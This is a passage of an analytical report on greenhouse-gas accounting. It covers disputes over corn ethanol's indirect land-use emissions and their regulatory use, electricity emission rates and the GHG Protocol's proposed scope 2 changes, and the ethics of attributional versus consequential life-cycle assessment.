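Replacing the EPA's domestic figure with this one raises ethanol's estimated emissions from 21 per cent below petrol's to 24 per cent above. The same replacement in GREET leaves ethanol's emissions 3 per cent below petrol's.

The 95 per cent interval for the rise in corn prices runs from 5 to 70 per cent, but the interval for net new cropland runs only from 1.8 to 2.5 million hectares. A price rise near 5 per cent would lead to far less new cropland than that, so the land interval apparently leaves out uncertainty about the price rise.

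*Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”* (Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) disputed nearly every step. Its lead author works at Purdue University, and two of its seven authors work at Argonne, which develops GREET. *Reply to Taheripour et al* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) answered point by point. Four of the disagreements could change the result substantially.

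The first concerns how the land was used before. Taheripour and colleagues examined aerial photographs and satellite records for fields in two counties, one in Nebraska and one in Iowa. They found that many of the supposedly new fields had been farmed before, had lain idle for less than ten years, and had returned to crops when corn prices rose. Ploughing such land releases much less carbon than ploughing old grassland. Lark and colleagues replied that they took their areas from a government land survey, which identifies pasture and land in the Conservation Reserve Program, a scheme that pays farmers to keep fields under permanent cover. They said they had used the satellite map only to fill in local conditions such as soil. This largely answers the objection to their acreage, and two counties are weak evidence against a national estimate anyway.

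The critics have a better case on soil carbon. They argued that the formula for carbon loss was meant for undisturbed grassland, and that it may overstate losses by a factor of two to eight where the true losses are small. Dividing the whole 29.7 grams by that factor would leave between 4 and 15, although the factor applies only to soil carbon, and only on some of the land. Some of Lark's co-authors had themselves warned in 2019 that the formula might overstate losses on previously farmed land. They now say they have re-examined the studies behind it, and that many of the grasslands in those studies had once been cultivated, grazed or mown. But they accept that direct measurements of reserve land before and after ploughing are notably lacking.

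A third argument is about fertiliser. Taheripour and colleagues contend that ordinary footprints already include nitrous oxide from growing corn, so adding another 9 grams counts it twice. Lark and colleagues answer that the EPA had reported emissions from average farming separately from those caused by land-use change, and that they replaced only the land-use-change emissions. This is a good defence of the comparison with the EPA's figure, but it doesn't obviously cover GREET, whose fertiliser data, according to the critics, already reflect what farmers do under the mandate. Without the 9 grams, the GREET version would put ethanol's emissions about 13 per cent below petrol's.

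Finally, the two groups disagree about what would have happened without the mandate. Taheripour and colleagues note that Congress decides how much reserve land to pay for and had cut the funding, so the land might have left the programme anyway. Lark and colleagues rely on how land moved in and out of the reserve in the past, but we can't tell from that what Congress would have done. Taheripour and colleagues also say that oil prices and a ban on a rival fuel additive explain some of the extra ethanol. That matters for judging the mandate, but much less for a figure per megajoule, because if the mandate caused less of the ethanol, it also caused less land conversion.

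### Checking predictions against observed land

The 2022 study by Lark and colleagues comes closest in this dispute to testing the earlier predictions, and the predictions did poorly. The EPA had projected that land-use change inside the United States would slightly reduce emissions. The 2008 projection was that 56 billion litres of ethanol would lead to 2.2 million hectares of new American cropland, or about 39 hectares per million litres. Lark and colleagues estimated about 100 hectares per million litres, more than twice as much. So the 2008 projection, which critics often treat as far too high, may have been too low for the United States, the only country where researchers have checked in this way.

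The higher domestic figure doesn't show that the world total was too low as well. If American farmers ploughed more land than expected, they probably had more grain left to export, and farmers elsewhere had less to replace. The 24 per cent result doesn't account for this connection, because it adds the new domestic figure to the EPA's old figure for the rest of the world. Lark and colleagues acknowledge that a full reanalysis with consistent boundaries would be better. They also call their result a lower bound, because they did not estimate any effect abroad. That is true of the land-use emissions if their domestic estimate is right and the foreign effect isn't negative, but the combined total of 115.7 grams isn't necessarily a lower bound.

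The study also estimates the mandate's effect with a statistical model rather than observing it directly. Corn was 77 per cent more expensive in the 2006–2010 crop years than in the five years before, and the model attributed less than half of that rise to the mandate and the rest to other shocks to the market. Anyone who simply compared prices or cropland before and after 2007 would have attributed the whole change to ethanol. But Dale and Kim's objection still applies, because nobody can observe the same years without the expanded mandate.

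Individual steps are easier to check. Researchers can measure the carbon in soil samples, and Lark and colleagues had tested the carbon model used in their 2022 study against such measurements. Taheripour and colleagues replotted the results for grassland. Many measured losses lay between 0 and 20 tonnes of carbon per hectare, but the model predicted none below 10, and it overshot by about 20 tonnes where measured losses were low. Lark and colleagues replied that, as far as they knew, nobody had rigorously tested the carbon factors in the rival models. Both points are fair. The test identified an error that users of the 2022 model can correct, but without similar tests they can't tell whether the rival models' carbon factors are better or worse.

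This domestic evidence leaves out most of the chain of market responses. About four-fifths of the new cropland in the 2008 projection was outside the United States, where the effect of American ethanol is hard to separate from the effects of local roads, land laws and demand for beef. Researchers can use the domestic record to improve their assumptions about American farmers, but they can learn little from it about how much forest a Brazilian farmer clears because corn prices rose in Chicago.

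### What regulators did with the numbers

The EPA had to use its estimate to decide whether corn ethanol met the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires conventional biofuels to cut life-cycle emissions by at least 20 per cent compared with petrol. With petrol at 93.1 grams, the limit was about 74.5, and the EPA's projection for corn ethanol was 73.2. Ethanol passed by 1.3 grams, though the land-use term alone was 26.3. A pass-or-fail rule is very poorly suited to an estimate this rough, because changing one assumption can reverse the result. Ethanol would have failed if the EPA had assumed no domestic land-use effect instead of a reduction of 3.8 grams.

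California's fuel standard gives each fuel a score per megajoule, so a small error in the land-use term changes the score slightly rather than deciding whether the fuel qualifies. The regulator lowered corn ethanol's land-use term from 30 to 19.8 grams in 2015 after revising its modelling. A distillery can lower the rest of its score by burning less gas, but it can't change the land-use term, which is the same for every distillery that uses corn. That seems right for an effect that works through the world price, since turning a careful farmer's bushel into fuel raises the price as much as using any other.

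This is also why Searchinger and colleagues expected rules against growing biofuel crops on newly cleared land to have little effect. Fuel producers would buy crops from existing fields, and food producers would then clear new land to replace them.

The European Union limits how much fuel from crops with a high risk of indirect land-use change can count towards national targets, instead of charging a number of grams for each crop. Under its 2018 renewable energy directive, the limit falls to zero by the end of 2030. A crop is high-risk if its cultivation has been spreading quickly enough onto forest and other carbon-rich land. When the European Commission first applied this test in 2019, palm oil was the only major crop that met it. The test relies on observed expansion, so it needs no elasticities, but it doesn't show that biofuels caused the expansion. A limit on one crop also allows the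 same displacement between crops. If fuel producers switch from palm oil to rapeseed oil, food manufacturers may buy the palm oil.

International aviation has its own scheme, CORSIA, which publishes default emissions for alternative jet fuels, including a value for indirect land-use change. American producers may use those figures when they claim a federal tax credit for clean fuel, but since the start of 2026 they have had to leave out the land-use value. The same litre of crop-based jet fuel can therefore have a lower official footprint for American tax purposes than for an airline's climate obligations.

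The change comes from the budget law of July 2025. As the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explains in the background to its proposed rules, *Section 45Z Clean Fuel Production Credit* (2026), the credit takes its definition of life-cycle emissions from the Clean Air Act, which expressly includes "significant emissions from land use changes". Congress kept that definition but required the emissions rate for fuel produced after 31 December 2025 to exclude anything attributed to indirect land-use change. Under the IRS notice *Section 45Z Clean Fuel Production Credit; Emissions Rates* (2026), in force since 8 September, producers who use an older version of the official model must subtract the land-use value from its total. The broader rules were still under final consideration on that date, according to an IRS announcement (2026).

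The effect on the credit can be large. The credit is worth up to a dollar a gallon before inflation adjustments, if the producer meets certain labour conditions. The producer multiplies that dollar by

(50 − emissions rate)/50,

with the rate in kilograms per million British thermal units, and rounds the fraction to the nearest tenth. Suppose a distillery's ethanol comes to 42 grams per megajoule, including the 7.4 grams in GREET's 2020 defaults. That is 44.3 in the credit's units, which earns 10 cents a gallon. Without the 7.4 grams the rate is 36.5, which earns 30 cents. With the EPA's 26.3 grams in place of GREET's 7.4, the same fuel would be over the limit of 50 and earn nothing.

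### A wide range against a zero

A range from 7 to 104 grams is embarrassing for a method meant to guide decisions. A distiller might reasonably ask why anyone should charge for the possible loss of a forest on another continent when experts' estimates of the charge differ by more than a factor of ten.

Without the first estimate, the global totals in the table range from 7 to 30. Much of that spread follows from a few assumptions about yields, cropland-pasture and soil, some of which can be tested by measurement. But agreement among the middle figures is weak evidence that they are right, because models of this kind often share data and methods. The one study based on what happened in American fields also disagreed sharply with the domestic part of two of those figures.

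Some conclusions hold despite the disagreement. Searchinger and colleagues tested a far more favourable case, in which higher yields supplied a fifth of the replacement grain, each cleared hectare released half as much carbon, and better technology doubled ethanol's saving before land use to 40 per cent. The payback time fell from 167 years to 34, so emissions still rose slightly over 30 years. But with the direct footprints that GREET and the EPA later used, the conclusion about corn ethanol depends on which land-use estimate is right. A fuel made from waste that nobody else would have used needs no land under any of these estimates, so the disagreement does not affect it.

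Leaving out the land-use effect doesn't avoid the uncertainty either, because it gives the same answer as setting the effect to zero, which is lower than every global total in the table. Earlier researchers had often mentioned the effect but left it out because it was hard to quantify, which in practice meant choosing the estimate most favourable to biofuels.

A positive charge can still be worse than none. A charge of *c* grams is closer to the truth than zero only if the true value is more than half of *c*. California's 19.8 is closer than zero if the true value is above 9.9 grams, which most of the estimates support. Someone who trusts GREET's 7.4 should think zero is closer than 19.8, though charging 7.4 would be better still.

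Counting emissions from land cleared elsewhere as zero is easier to defend as an accounting rule than as an estimate. An attributional footprint of the fuel's own supply chain can leave those emissions out without error, because it isn't a prediction. But such a rule is a poor basis for paying people to reduce emissions, because the government may pay for reductions that don't occur.

The American credit doesn't apply that rule consistently, though. Gas made from manure can earn credit for the methane that the manure would have released if the farm had kept its old practices, and only manure-based fuels are allowed an emissions rate below zero. So the tax formula includes a comparison with what would otherwise have happened that lowers a fuel's score, but excludes one that usually raises it. The IRS has already run into a problem with the manure comparison, because a new farm has no old practices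 and its owner might start with the most polluting ones to earn a larger credit for stopping. The IRS has therefore withheld the farm-specific calculation from farms that open after 8 September 2026 until it works out a baseline that owners can't inflate.

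## Electricity emissions and the rules for company carbon reports

Analysts have three defensible figures for the emissions of a kilowatt-hour, even though market responses should be easier to predict for electricity than for farmland. Grid operators know which plants ran in every hour, and nobody has to guess what grew on a site before. Companies, researchers and standard-setters are arguing about which of the three figures belong in corporate carbon reports.

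### Three figures for one kilowatt-hour

The grid average is total emissions divided by total electricity output within a chosen grid boundary. The short-run margin is the change in emissions when existing plants run more or less in response to demand. The long-run margin is the change in emissions when demand affects which plants investors build or owners close.

Suppose a grid gets half its power from wind, dams and nuclear plants, which burn no fossil fuel. Another 30 per cent comes from gas, which emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and 20 per cent from coal, which emits 900. Gas plants meet extra demand in 60 per cent of hours and coal plants in the other 40 per cent. If the extra demand lasts, investors eventually meet it with 70 per cent new wind and solar power and 30 per cent new gas. The table applies the three figures to a new data centre that uses 100 million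 kilowatt-hours a year.

| Figure | Calculation | Per kWh | Data centre, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid average | 0.3 × 400 + 0.2 × 900 | 300 g | 30,000 t |
| Short-run margin | 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 900 | 600 g | 60,000 t |
| Long-run margin | 0.3 × 400 | 120 g | 12,000 t |

The long-run margin isn't always the lowest. If the data centre's demand mainly keeps an old coal plant open, it is 900 grams.

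Ekvall distinguishes the short-run margin, where capacity stays fixed, from the long-run margin, where capacity changes until the risk of a shortage is the same as before. The terms do not refer to the near and distant future, though people often read them that way. Electricity use in 2050 will have short-run effects on the plants that exist then, while use in 2020 can have long-run effects on plants that open or close between 2020 and 2035. Some analysts therefore prefer "operating margin" and "build margin", although "build" leaves out plant closures.

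One household's demand counts towards the long-run margin because of the expected-value argument described earlier, which treats a tiny chance of triggering a whole power plant as equal to a small, certain increase in capacity. Ekvall compares the lighting in one house to a drop in the sea, and notes that the sea is made up almost entirely of such drops. The argument determines how much capacity to count, but not whether that capacity is a wind farm or a coal plant.

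Most changes in demand have both kinds of effect. Even switching off a lamp can affect investment, because investors judge future demand partly from today's market. In theory, then, the best figure comes from running a model of the whole energy system twice, with and without the change, and subtracting one result from the other. Ekvall describes several problems with this:

- The effects have no natural end, because the plants built in response will themselves need replacing. Someone has to choose when to stop.
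- A model that covers decades usually divides each year into only a few periods, while an hour-by-hour model may cover only one year.
- The result varies greatly with assumptions about construction costs, fuel prices and future policy.
- Within a single scenario, the result can change completely depending on whether demand or something else drives the growth of wind power.

He concludes that the real effect of a small change in demand will stay "basically unknown". A model can serve as a reminder of the uncertainty but can't remove much of it. He suggests using new gas plants as a first approximation, with old coal and old nuclear plants as the extremes.

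Even a range that wide can help with a decision. Suppose a heat pump delivers three kilowatt-hours of heat for each one of electricity, and the alternative is a boiler that emits 200 grams per kilowatt-hour of heat. The heat pump is cleaner if its electricity emits less than 600 grams per kilowatt-hour. Gas and nuclear power are well below that threshold and coal is above it, so the homeowner mainly needs to know how long extra demand would keep coal plants running.

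### Testing the figures

Average and short-run marginal emissions can move in opposite directions. Holland, Kotchen and colleagues (2022), in *Why marginal CO2 emissions are not decreasing for US electricity*, estimated that average emissions from American electricity fell by 28 per cent in about a decade, while marginal emissions rose by 7 per cent. Marginal emissions rose mainly because coal plants accounted for more of the change in output when demand changed.

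For example, suppose coal supplies 60 per cent of a grid's power and runs around the clock, while gas supplies 20 per cent and follows demand. The average is 620 grams and the short-run margin is 400. Then gas becomes cheap and runs around the clock, supplying 50 per cent, while coal falls to 20 per cent and starts following demand. The average drops to 380 grams, but the margin rises to 900. A company that tracked only the average would think using more electricity had become less harmful.

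Holland and his co-authors applied their estimates to an American government target that half of new cars should be electric by 2030. They found that extra emissions from power plants would probably cancel more than half of the reduction from burning less petrol, unless the grid changed substantially. That condition matters because the grid will change over the many years a car lasts. Estimates from past hours show how existing plants respond, so they are little help in predicting which new plants the cars will lead to.

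In *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid with a long-run marginal emission rate*, Gagnon and Cole (2022) modelled the American grid with and without extra demand, then checked which emission rate best predicted the difference in emissions. The long-run marginal rate did better than both the average rate and the short-run marginal rate. This is good evidence against using short-run rates for lasting changes in demand. However, the outcomes came from a model, not a real grid, so the test can't show whether the model predicts investment correctly.

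Ibañez and Freier (2023) give batteries as an example of the same gap in *Don't Trust, Verify*, a paper on accounting for Bitcoin's electricity use. A battery may charge from fossil-fuel plants and so have high short-run emissions, yet make it worthwhile to build more wind and solar farms. They also complain that marginal accounting assigns clean power to established users and dirty power to newcomers. That is true of a calculation that compares emissions before and after a newcomer arrives, but not of a marginal rate that applies to everyone, because an old bakery and a new data centre on the grid above each add 600 grams by using one more kilowatt-hour.

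### What companies report now

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol) calls emissions from purchased electricity, steam, heat and cooling "scope 2". Since 2015 it has asked companies for two scope 2 figures. The location-based figure uses the grid's average emissions rate, and the market-based figure is based on the company's contracts and certificates.

Suppose a data centre on the grid with the 300-gram average uses 10 megawatt-hours of electricity an hour, or 240 a day. Its location-based figure is 72 tonnes a day. It also buys certificates for 240 megawatt-hours of solar power a day, all generated during the 12 hours of daylight. If the rules let it match certificates to consumption over a year, its market-based figure is zero, even though it uses half its electricity at night.

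Both figures are attributional because they divide existing emissions among users. Neither includes a marginal emissions rate or shows whether buying the certificates changed emissions.

Buying clean power may often change emissions very little. Xu, Ricks and colleagues (2024), in *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies*, used a model of the power system to compare ways of buying it. In the model, matching a year's consumption with a year's clean generation had little or no effect on long-run emissions. Matching consumption hour by hour reduced emissions substantially but cost more.

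The market's response explains this. A company can buy certificates from a wind farm that already exists, which adds no new power. Even if it contracts for a new solar farm, the extra midday power lowers the midday price, and another developer may drop a similar project that would otherwise have gone ahead without a contract. A buyer who must also match its electricity use at night can't rely on cheap solar power alone, so it has to pay for storage or for clean plants that run after dark. Fewer of those would exist without such buyers. Riepin, Jenkins and colleagues (2025) add that hourly matching speeds up the adoption of newer clean technologies, which could reduce emissions beyond the buyer's own grid.

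These results depend on the assumption that wind and solar farms are often profitable without a corporate buyer. Where banks won't lend to a project until someone signs a long contract, an annual purchase can determine whether the project gets built.

### The proposal for hourly matching

In October 2025 the Protocol asked for comments on a revision of its scope 2 rules. A working group of about 45 experts had spent two years on it. The 2015 rules require a company to match certificates to its consumption "as close as possible" in time, which in practice has allowed annual matching. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the main changes to the market-based figure would be these:

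- Large companies would have to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour.
- The certificates would have to come from plants that could plausibly deliver power to the place where the company uses it.
- Customers would share the claim to clean power that they already pay for through standard tariffs.
- For unmatched consumption, a company would use the residual mix, meaning the emissions rate of the power that nobody has claimed. If no residual mix exists, it would use a rate for fossil-fuel power.

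Smaller companies could keep using annual matching, and companies without hourly meter readings could use a standard daily profile. A "legacy clause" would keep existing long-term contracts eligible.

In the example, the solar certificates would cover only the 120 megawatt-hours that the data centre uses in daylight. Suppose other buyers have claimed 40 per cent of the grid's output, all of it emission-free. The other 60 per cent then accounts for all the emissions, so the residual mix is 300/0.6 = 500 kilograms per megawatt-hour. For the other 120 megawatt-hours it uses, the data centre would report 120 × 500 kilograms, or 60 tonnes a day, instead of the zero it reports now.

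Supporters say hourly matching brings the inventory closer to what happens on a grid, because solar power at noon doesn't run servers at midnight. Opponents reply that the market-based figure records what a company buys, not what it uses, so the two need no physical link. Additivity doesn't settle the dispute, because both methods can add up to the grid's total. Annual matching can do so if nobody claims the same power twice and everyone else uses a correct residual mix. Hourly matching can too, if the data centre's 120 surplus megawatt-hours go back into the daytime mix for other users.

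### What the consultation found

The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and the GHG Protocol published its first summary in July. The corrected August version of the *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) counts 1,072 responses, including 466 from companies, 92 from non-profit organisations, and 44 from academics and researchers.

Only 22 per cent of respondents, and 12 per cent of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, an August news report from Trellis. Reporting programmes and data providers were more favourable, while non-profit groups and academics were split. The rule on deliverable power did somewhat better, with more supporters than opponents among non-profit groups, governments, academics and consultants, but not among companies.

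The critics' main worry was that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric have made a similar argument. Critics also pointed to the costs of data and auditing, and many thought hourly matching should be optional. Supporters answered that hourly matching is already spreading in some markets. Google, for example, tracks its clean power by the hour (Stauffer 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

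Companies that would bear the rule's costs sent far more responses to the consultation than researchers did, and the respondents weren't a representative sample. The low support is good evidence that many companies would resist the rule, but weak evidence about whether it would reduce emissions. Tim Mohin, the Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis that a plurality of respondents wanted a more rigorous standard. That is compatible with 22 per cent support for the rule if some of them wanted the standard made more rigorous in other ways.

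According to the minutes in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the Protocol's staff grouped the arguments into two theories of how corporate purchases reduce emissions. Under the "Three Pillars" theory, purchases reduce emissions when new plants generate the power, on a connected grid and in the same hours as the company uses it. Under the "Market Expansion" theory, they do so when the rules are easy, because more companies then join and more money reaches renewable energy around the world.

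The disagreement is largely about two quantities. Let *a* be the new clean power that results from each megawatt-hour claimed under annual matching, and *h* the same quantity under hourly matching. If a fraction *p* of the claimed volume survives the stricter rule, hourly matching produces more new clean power when

*p* × *h* > *a*.

Suppose *h* is 0.6. If *a* is 0.05, hourly matching does better if more than a twelfth of the volume remains. If *a* is 0.3, more than half must remain. The modelling suggests that *a* is often small, which favours the stricter rule, but nobody has good evidence on *p* because no comparable rule has applied to companies worldwide.

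These are consequential arguments about an attributional figure. GHG Protocol reports that most of the 770 people who commented on the definition of scope 2 supported basing it on attributional accounting. Yet many respondents also wanted scope 2 to reward purchases that change the grid, while others called it a neutral measure of each company's share of emissions. A rule can divide emissions better and also encourage better purchases, but evidence that it does one doesn't prove that it does the other.

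Under the changes proposed for the location-based figure, a company could lower its reported emissions without lowering total emissions. Companies would have to use the most precise emissions data that are free, public and from a credible source, which could mean hourly averages. Suppose a grid's emissions average 150 kilograms per megawatt-hour at noon and 450 at night, but the same gas plants, which emit 400 kilograms per megawatt-hour, respond to changes in demand at both times. A company that moves one megawatt-hour of consumption from night to noon lowers its reported emissions by 300 kilograms, while total emissions stay the same. The hourly average describes the noon power mix more accurately than a yearly average does, but it doesn't show how emissions change when demand changes. Some respondents doubted for similar reasons that such shifts actually reduce emissions.

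### The rival proposal to credit avoided emissions

Another approach is to let a company report an estimate of how much its purchase reduces emissions. Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a non-profit that promotes this approach, told Trellis that it is "a third option" besides strict rules and easy ones, and that it is cheaper and does more for the climate. Under this approach, a company could support solar power wherever it displaces the most coal, even on a grid where the company has no operations.

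The working group had drafted a measure of this kind alongside the hourly rules. Minutes from June 2025 (GHG Protocol, 2025) describe a draft that combined the operating and build margins and required each project to pass tests of additionality, meaning that the project would not have happened anyway. The regulatory test excluded projects that the law already required. The timing test required the buyer's commitment to come before the final decision to invest. A project also had to be of a type on an approved list or show that it needed the extra income.

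Suppose that gas plants emitting 400 kilograms per megawatt-hour respond to changes in demand during the day, and that the plants responding at night are mostly coal and average 800. The data centre uses 120 megawatt-hours by day and 120 by night, so it adds 120 × 0.4 + 120 × 0.8 = 144 tonnes a day. A solar farm that generates 240 megawatt-hours in daylight avoids 240 × 0.4 = 96 tonnes. The table compares the solar purchase with two others of the same size.

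| Purchase | Added by data centre | Avoided by solar farm | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New solar farm on the same grid | 144 t | 96 t | +48 t |
| New solar farm where it displaces only coal | 144 t | 216 t | −72 t |
| Solar farm that investors would have built anyway | 144 t | 0 t | +144 t |

The second row is McCormick's case for buying power elsewhere. The third row shows why the additionality tests matter, since there is no saving if investors would have built the solar farm anyway.

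The table uses only the operating margin, but the result also depends on the weight given to the build margin. If the build margin is 120 kilograms for both the consumption and the solar power, then on that margin alone the consumption adds 28.8 tonnes and the solar power avoids 28.8, for no net change. Weighting the two margins equally therefore reduces the first row's result from +48 tonnes to +24.

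The Protocol consulted separately on avoided emissions. GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) reports 185 responses, more than half of them from the United States. Of the 133 people who said whether the proposed formula was appropriate, 84 (63 per cent) said no. The vote was against this formula rather than consequential accounting as such. Many opponents objected to the amount of hourly data it required. Others objected that it counted only the emissions a project avoids, whereas the working group's complete plan had also counted the emissions that consumption adds and taken the difference. Under the published formula, the data centre in the first row would report a saving of 96 tonnes while total emissions rose by 48.

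Supporters valued the method because it directs money towards projects that do the most, and because it can recognise batteries and flexible demand, which an inventory shows only as extra consumption. They and the critics raised several practical problems:

- Tests differ in how easily an auditor can check them. About two-thirds of those who rated the regulatory test wanted to make it compulsory, and about half wanted the same for the timing test. Many respondents considered a financial test among the strongest, but it relies on confidential data, and only 17 per cent wanted to require it.
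- For the build margin, 70 per cent of those who answered accepted a method that looks at recently built plants. It is easy to audit, but it can mislead when a grid is changing quickly, and it ignores closures.
- Most respondents wanted companies to recalculate the savings every year, using actual results. But if the project itself helps to clean up the grid, its reported savings shrink over time. Some therefore wanted to fix the baseline at the start.
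- A buyer, a utility and the owner of a battery could all claim the same avoided tonne.

A few respondents argued that no single marginal plant exists, and that such estimates are useful for research but not for company reports. They have a point about precision, but a grid's total emissions do change when demand changes, even if no one can name the plant responsible. Their objection is therefore really to the uncertainty of the estimate. Ekvall's warning applies fully here, because a company would want to publish a definite number of tonnes.

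### Separate statements instead of one total

The Protocol's answer is to keep the two kinds of figure in different parts of a company's report. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026), published in March, describes four possible statements:

1. A physical inventory would divide emissions according to physical flows of goods and services, with averages for shared pools such as a grid. It would remain the foundation of the report.
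2. A market-based inventory would divide emissions according to contracts and certificates.
3. An impact statement would estimate how a company's actions change global emissions, compared with a baseline in which the company did not act.
4. A statement of other indicators would cover quantities not measured in tonnes, such as money contributed to climate projects.

The two inventories are attributional and the impact statement is consequential. In July the working group paused the fourth statement to focus on the second and third.

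GHG Protocol (2026) says companies that want to start before the rules are final should report the categories separately and "without netting between categories". Under hourly matching, the data centre's market-based figure was 60 tonnes, and its new solar farm avoided 96. Netting them gives minus 36 tonnes, so the company could call itself better than carbon neutral, even though total emissions rose by 48 tonnes by the same short-run estimates. The 60 tonnes are a share of actual emissions, while the 96 are a difference from a world without the solar farm, so the net figure measures neither the company's share of emissions nor the change it caused. This advice resembles Brander and Wylie's rule against subtracting avoided emissions from a product's footprint. The working group's earlier plan for netting was different because it subtracted one estimated change from another.

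Separate statements also address a complaint in the GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* (2025), which argues that no single number can measure accountability, performance, risk and the effect of climate projects at once. EFRAG (2026), which advises the European Union on corporate reporting standards, sees the structure as an attempt to fix real gaps but has several concerns, including that the Protocol hasn't made clear whether it is writing new accounting rules, a broader reporting framework or both.

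Companies may also advertise whichever statement looks best. The data centre could have a physical figure of 72 tonnes, a market-based figure of 60 and an avoided-emissions figure of 96, all correctly calculated. Separate headings keep accountants from wrongly adding these together, but the company could still quote only the avoided emissions in an advertisement. The size of this risk will depend largely on what the Protocol allows companies to claim from each statement.

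### The position in December 2026

The Protocol has neither adopted nor dropped hourly matching. Its Independent Standards Board, which approves changes to the standards, held an informal, nonbinding poll at its July meeting. A supermajority supported in principle developing two market-based measures, one for each theory of how purchases work. Each measure would have its own requirements and support different claims. GHG Protocol lists three options for later: requiring both measures, making both optional, or requiring the first and making the second optional. Pieter Gagnon, who co-wrote the long-run margin study, is a member of the board.

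Reporting two market-based figures would avoid a choice between the theories, but one company could then report both zero and 60 tonnes for the same electricity. If the stricter figure is optional, companies with a poor result may leave it out.

The rules are now part of a plan by GHG Protocol and ISO to merge their corporate carbon standards into one. As of November, GHG Protocol expected to publish a draft for consultation in the second quarter of 2027, and it plans to publish the final standard in the last quarter of 2028. The 2015 guidance remains in effect until then.

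Other organisations may change company behaviour sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative's new net-zero standard makes hourly matching optional for now. But Wright (2026) reported in late November, in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*, that major electricity users will have to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. The data centre could then still use its annual certificates to report zero emissions, but it would also have to disclose that only half its electricity use coincided with the solar power it bought.

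## Which method measures responsibility, and whether both are needed

Readers who see both of the data centre's figures still have to decide which emissions it should be held responsible for. Life-cycle researchers have argued about this since at least 2000, when Ekvall compared their methods with theories of moral philosophy. In a sharp exchange in 2018 and 2019, Weidema argued that responsibility is always about consequences, and Brander replied that a company can't determine what it is responsible for from consequences alone.

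### Duties and consequences

*Normative ethics and methodology for life cycle assessment* (Ekvall, Tillman and Molander, 2005) links each type of assessment to a theory of what makes an action good, and Brander and colleagues develop the link. In duty-based ethics, or deontology, whether an action is good depends on whether it follows a rule. One of Immanuel Kant's rules forbids treating people merely as a means, so harming an innocent person is wrong even if it makes everyone else happier. In consequentialism, whether an action is good depends on its results, with everyone's interests given equal weight.

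The UNEP/SETAC definitions fit this pattern fairly well, since the attributional one relies on a "normative rule" and the consequential one on the expected effects of a decision. Consequential assessment is also impartial in the way consequentialism is, because a hectare of cleared forest counts the same whether or not it lies in the company's supply chain.

Ekvall and his co-authors illustrate the choice with a conference site that has its own hydropower. Suppose the site uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year and sells the rest to the grid. An attributional study may count the electricity it uses as hydropower, with almost no emissions. But the site can't sell the power it uses, and if gas plants emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour make up the difference, a consequential study assigns the site 40 tonnes of emissions a year. The owners built a dam, so they might well think it unfair to be held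 responsible for somebody else's gas plant. Ekvall and his colleagues accept that consequential results can seem unfair and that attributional results can lead to decisions that harm the environment. They conclude that each method can be criticized from the other's moral standpoint and that neither is superior.

They also warn that consequential studies can encourage badly designed systems. Schaubroeck discusses Ekvall's 2000 example of a country that exports surplus renewable power but meets extra demand with fossil power from abroad. If the country cut its power cables to its neighbours, extra demand would use up the surplus instead and the consequential figure for a kilowatt-hour would fall, but the neighbours would lose their clean imports. Schaubroeck replies that a consequential study has to include what the neighbours do next. He is right, because cutting the cables is a decision with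 consequences, though an analyst who assessed only single kilowatt-hours would miss them.

### Where the parallel is loose

Unlike Kant's rule, which permits or forbids an action, an attributional account gives a number of tonnes of emissions, which matter mainly because of their effect on the climate. Schaubroeck therefore regards attributional assessment as partly consequential, with some rules added.

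The added rules also lack the wide acceptance that moral rules have. Almost every country has endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but nobody has a recognised duty to divide a heat-and-power plant's emissions by price. Nor has society agreed that a supermarket shopper should be held responsible for mining that finished years ago. Schaubroeck concludes that attributional assessment still needs ethical acceptance, whereas consequential ethics already has it. The claim about consequential ethics is too strong, because most people would reject forced labour even if it raised total wellbeing. Schaubroeck himself uses forced labour to show how the two kinds of ethics can clash.

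Ekvall's 2000 paper drew on a more recognisable moral rule: "actions are good to the extent that they support good systems". On that view, buying from a clean supplier is good because it supports a clean system, even if total emissions don't fall that year. An attributional study would help the buyer judge the system, and the allocation key would be only a tool for doing so.

A consequentialist could also follow attributional rules because people who follow them usually get better results than people who work out every case from scratch. Drivers stop at red lights on empty roads for much the same reason. So an analyst's choice of method doesn't show which moral theory they hold.

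### The case that responsibility is always consequential

Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2018), in *Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, distinguish three ideas of what a company is responsible for:

- Value-chain responsibility covers the activities that add value to its product.
- Supply-chain responsibility covers the activities that supply the product.
- Consequential responsibility covers the activities that change because of what the company decides.

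Each idea calls for a different model of the product system. Under the old European milk quota, for instance, someone who bought a litre of milk would be responsible for the cow's environmental impact on the supply-chain view. On the consequential view, the buyer would be responsible for the impact of whatever replaced the milk powder that would otherwise have been made from that litre.

Weidema and colleagues accept that no system model is right in general, but they argue that all three ideas ultimately depend on consequences. They take being responsible to mean responding to the concerns of the people a system affects. Even a company that draws its boundary around a supply chain assesses that chain by its effects on society, and takes responsibility for those effects. The company would be inconsistent if it answered for the consequences of what its suppliers do but not for those of its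 own decisions. They conclude that a responsible company must always answer for the consequential system, and may add the rest of its value or supply chain if it wishes.

Brander and colleagues quote Weidema and his co-authors as saying that responsibility implies a focus on consequences that people can meaningfully act upon and change. A company can't change what a mine did ten years ago. On this view, though, it can be responsible for failing to act, and the best thing it can do for society is to make whichever improvement achieves the most for the money, even one unrelated to its own products.

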